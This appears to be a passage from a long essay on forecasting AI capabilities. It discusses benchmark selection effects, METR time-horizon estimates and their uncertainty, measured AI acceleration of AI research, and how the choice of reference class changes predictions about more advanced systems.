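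A low score can also result from how people chose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and its makers tested each one on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Models that scored above 90% on other tests did poorly on this one at first. A model that could answer half of all expert questions would still score close to zero if the makers kept only the questions it got wrong. For a person, a score near zero would suggest almost no expert knowledge, but for that model it reflects the selection. The scores of later models are more informative, because nobody used those models to choose the questions.

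### Comparisons that have worked

One successful comparison uses people only to measure the length of tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that these systems complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Megan Kinniment, who worked on the research, told IEEE Spectrum that she hadn't expected this length to grow along such a clear exponential curve. METR suggested that leading models might manage month-long tasks, of about 167 working hours, by 2030. The length doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4 and Mythos, and another 3.4 doublings would bring it to 167 hours.

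This forecast requires only that tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too, even if AI works differently from a person. METR checked this relationship on AI systems. The forecast could still fail if month-long tasks require something that shorter ones don't, such as learning on the job, or if progress slows.

The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, which drew partly on human psychology, worked for a similar reason, because the researchers fitted their predictions to results from AI models. Those predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar tasks, so even a link measured in AI models is safest to apply to tasks similar to the ones tested.

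In other cases, forecasters had a reason to expect a link found in humans to hold in machines before anyone had measured it there. For example, a system that learns from human writing could be expected to pick up human habits of reasoning, including content effects, and early LLMs did. The analogy was sound, but later training, probably the kind that rewards correct answers, broke the link in the best models.

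A law firm could use the bar exam in this way. It would give the exam to 20 existing AI systems, have each of them work on files from cases the firm had already closed, and ask its lawyers to grade the results without knowing which system produced them. If the systems with better exam scores also did clearly better work, the firm could use the exam to predict how well a new system of the same kind would do. It would have to run the trial again if developers started training systems on bar exam questions, or if the firm wanted a system to meet clients as well as read files.

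## What today's systems can show about more advanced ones

A law firm that tries out 20 AI systems learns something about the next one only if that system resembles them. Every forecast about advanced AI based on current systems depends on the same condition. Some people think such forecasts are impossible because nobody has built an advanced AI yet. Whether they are right depends on how strictly we interpret the definition of advanced AI as AI that matches or exceeds capable people across most intellectual work.

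### How far the systems of late 2026 qualify

The best current systems are advanced in some fields. Claude supplied key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which very few people could have done. But the definition also requires breadth. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

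Today's models seem particularly weak at judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is a reviewer's impression, but it fits METR's results.

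Current systems meet only part of the definition of advanced AI. They show that a system can be superb at proofs and poor at judgement, but not how uneven a system that met the whole definition would be. The definition partly limits that unevenness, because a system that meets it can't have severe weaknesses in most intellectual work, however far its strengths exceed ours.

### What a time horizon measures

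METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how close AI is to doing long pieces of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the task's length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those chances of success.

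The curve has a simple form. If t is a task's length and h is the 50% horizon, the odds of success are

(h/t)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Mythos had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which Mythos reached at a quarter of the length, so β is 1 and its odds are 16/t with t in hours. The curve then implies a 90% horizon of about 1 hour 47 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but the calculation shows how much a forecast depends on the reliability a user needs.

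A 50% horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same horizon might therefore succeed at largely different tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

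Estimates of the newest models' time horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long people would take. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos. Its November update added much longer tasks.

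The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too.

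Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles steadily, its ability may not grow steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

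Horizons are also shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate 80% horizons for real research work, and got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, while a company's researchers know their own code and work faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. The messiness of real work may explain the remaining factor of three or four.

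### How much AI research AI now does

AI research is a useful test of breadth because it combines programming, analysis, planning and judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

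Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. This variety may explain why the time horizons at OpenAI depend so heavily on the success rate required. By interpolation, agents succeeded half the time at tasks of roughly two hours, at least seven times the length at which Naam thinks they succeed 80% of the time. For Mythos on METR's tests, the ratio was about four. When agents nearly always finish some kinds of work and nearly always fail at others, their overall success rate declines only gradually as tasks get longer.

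These success rates also depend on which tasks researchers gave the agents. OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers handed over harder tasks, the figures understate progress. The same article reports that OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

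A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. At the central estimate of 1.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

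Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

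Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they may be too high. But they could be right even if overall progress only doubled. If AI made half of the necessary work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. Uneven ability limits the overall gain because the work AI doesn't speed up soon takes up most of the time.

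Some of the slow parts still need people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

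### The case for withholding judgement

Someone can accept all these measurements and still refuse to forecast what advanced AI will be like. Nobody has observed a system far better than people at most intellectual work, so any forecast about one has to extend a pattern outside the range in which researchers found it. A person who had measured water only between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius would have no reason to expect ice or steam.

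The design may change too. A system that kept learning as it worked, for example, might develop quite differently from today's. If AI speeds up research, such changes could come sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Many premises behind such forecasts are disputed. But if AI systems did most of the design work, their successors might have little in common with anything researchers have tested.

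Forecasts can fail even when the design doesn't change. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She was predicting one number, on a familiar test, less than a year ahead, while forecasting a cognitive profile would require predicting many numbers.

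Finally, current models are closely related. Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in a large space of possible minds, and LLMs as humanity's first contact with anything outside it. That gives forecasters two clusters of minds to learn from, but the two are not independent, because LLMs learned from text that humans wrote.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n cases all correlate with one another at ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single case. For independent cases it would be 1/n. The correlated cases therefore carry as much information about the average as

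n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Krakauer took his 39 models from just six companies, and he warns that they are not independent draws. If ρ is 0.7, they count as 39/27.6, or about 1.4 independent cases. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43. Even the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's study would count as about 1.4.

Nobody has measured ρ for this purpose, and 0.7 is only an assumption. At 0.2, the 39 models would count as 4.5 cases, which is still a very small sample for drawing conclusions about all the AI systems people could build.

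### What related cases can still show

A small sample can still refute a general claim. One system that proves hard theorems but can't design a useful evaluation is enough to show that the first ability doesn't guarantee the second, no matter how many related systems exist.

The formula also answers a question that many forecasters aren't asking. It measures what 39 models tell us about AI designs in general, but a company planning for next year wants to know about the successors of those models. Suppose we could score each system's unevenness, and that 70% of the variance in scores came from differences between families of AI and 30% from differences between members of a family. Two members of the same family would then correlate at 0.7. If we used the average of 39 relatives to predict another system, our typical error would be

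- √(0.3 + 0.3/39), or 0.55 standard deviations, if the new system belonged to the same family;
- √(1 + 0.7 + 0.3/39), or 1.31 standard deviations, if it belonged to an unrelated one.

If the true average of all designs were known, guessing it would give an error of 1 standard deviation. The 39 models are therefore a good guide to their own family but a bad one to others.

Closely related systems are particularly good for experiments because whatever they share cancels out when they are compared. The difference between two related systems has a variance of 0.6 on this scale, compared with 2 for unrelated systems. If researchers train two copies of one model differently, even more cancels out, and they can see what the training did.

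Evidence from current systems is therefore most useful for predicting successors built by similar methods, and developers have strong reasons to keep building on methods that work. The evidence gets weaker for later generations. If each new generation had a 20% chance of breaking with the old approach, the next generation would have an 80% chance of belonging to the same family, the third a 51% chance, and the tenth an 11% chance. It would then make much more sense to withhold judgement about the tenth generation than about the next one.

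### How the choice of past cases changes the forecast

Forecasters call the set of past cases they draw on a reference class. Different classes can lead to opposite answers to the same question. For example, if a system in 2029 proves theorems better than any mathematician, will it also be better than the average research manager at deciding which projects to fund?

If people are the reference class, an AI with one exceptional ability will probably be at least average in another, because very few people who are that exceptional in one ability are below average in another. Research managers are probably better than most people at choosing projects, but a forecast based on people would still be optimistic about the AI's ability to choose them.

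There is no single right way to sample all possible minds, so they can't be used to estimate how strongly the two abilities are correlated. Considering them only gives a reason not to assume a correlation.

Abilities have risen together across LLMs, which suggests that the system will choose projects better than today's models do. We can't tell from this whether it will choose them better than the manager does. METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, which puts the starting point near zero, but we can't estimate a rate of growth from one measurement.

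Past technologies suggest that advanced AI won't vary in its abilities as people do unless someone builds it to. Engineers improved aircraft where customers would pay, so aircraft fly faster and carry more than any bird but still can't land on a twig. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while their opponents extrapolate benchmark trends. The two camps can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the future because they use different reference classes.

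The best class for comparison is the one that shares whatever will produce the ability in question. For a model trained with current methods, that is mainly LLMs. Past technologies are a good guide to what companies will pay to improve, but a poor one to what a system might learn without anyone intending it. Making an aircraft faster doesn't give it other skills, but training a model on text about engineering may also teach it some law. People are a useful comparison when a system has learned a habit from human writing and later training hasn't removed it.

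A narrower reference class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. A forecaster who counted only models from one company, trained by one method, might have only five cases. The forecaster could reasonably start from LLMs in general and adjust for what is known about that company's methods.

### Predictions that could be checked

The three views of AI abilities make different predictions about future systems, although their defenders have seldom put them in a form that others could test. This is one way to do so:

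| Question | Human minds are a poor guide | Capable minds converge | Abilities follow training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do weaknesses close together as systems improve? | No, and some that seem odd to people remain | Yes, even without special training | They close where developers add practice and feedback |
| Does training on one skill lift others? | Perhaps, but not those that go together in people | Yes, across many fields | Mainly skills that share the same practice |
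| Does a new design with the old training keep the old profile? | No | Yes, if it is equally able | Mostly |
| Does the old design with very different training keep the old profile? | Not necessarily | Yes, once it is able enough | No |

Testing systems with new designs would distinguish the first view from the other two, and testing systems trained on very different data would distinguish convergence from the view that abilities depend on training.

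Researchers could test the second question now. They could take two copies of a base model, train one on mathematics with checkable answers and the other on the same amount of ordinary text, and then compare them on law, planning and judging research proposals, using tasks that neither copy had practised. They would have to decide in advance what counts as a broad gain. If the mathematics score rose by 20 points and scores in the other skills rose by 15, convergence would look right. If the other scores rose by only 1 or 2 points, that would favour the view that abilities follow training.

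Existing data offer early hints. METR's contrast between checkable work and judgement matches the training view's prediction. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because agents did worst at writing code for running models, even though automatic tests can check code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that between August and October they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which are much harder to check. The coding tasks may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't refute the training view, but it does count against the idea that AI will always master computer-checkable tasks first.

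Epoch's index is another way to check whether weaknesses shrink together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering despite a lower overall score. The best overall score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the separate scores rise at the same rate, Astra's software engineering was about five months behind its mathematics. If the convergence view is right, this gap will shrink in later models even if OpenAI makes no special effort to close it. If the gap shrinks only after OpenAI adds more training in software engineering, that would favour the training view.

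The position of those who withhold judgement about the profile has a testable consequence. If they are right, people who study current systems should be no better than chance at predicting a new design's strengths and weaknesses. Before anyone tests such a system, forecasters could write down which of 20 abilities will be above its own average and which below. If they repeatedly did much better than chance, the case for withholding judgement would be weaker, at least for designs about as new as the ones they had predicted.
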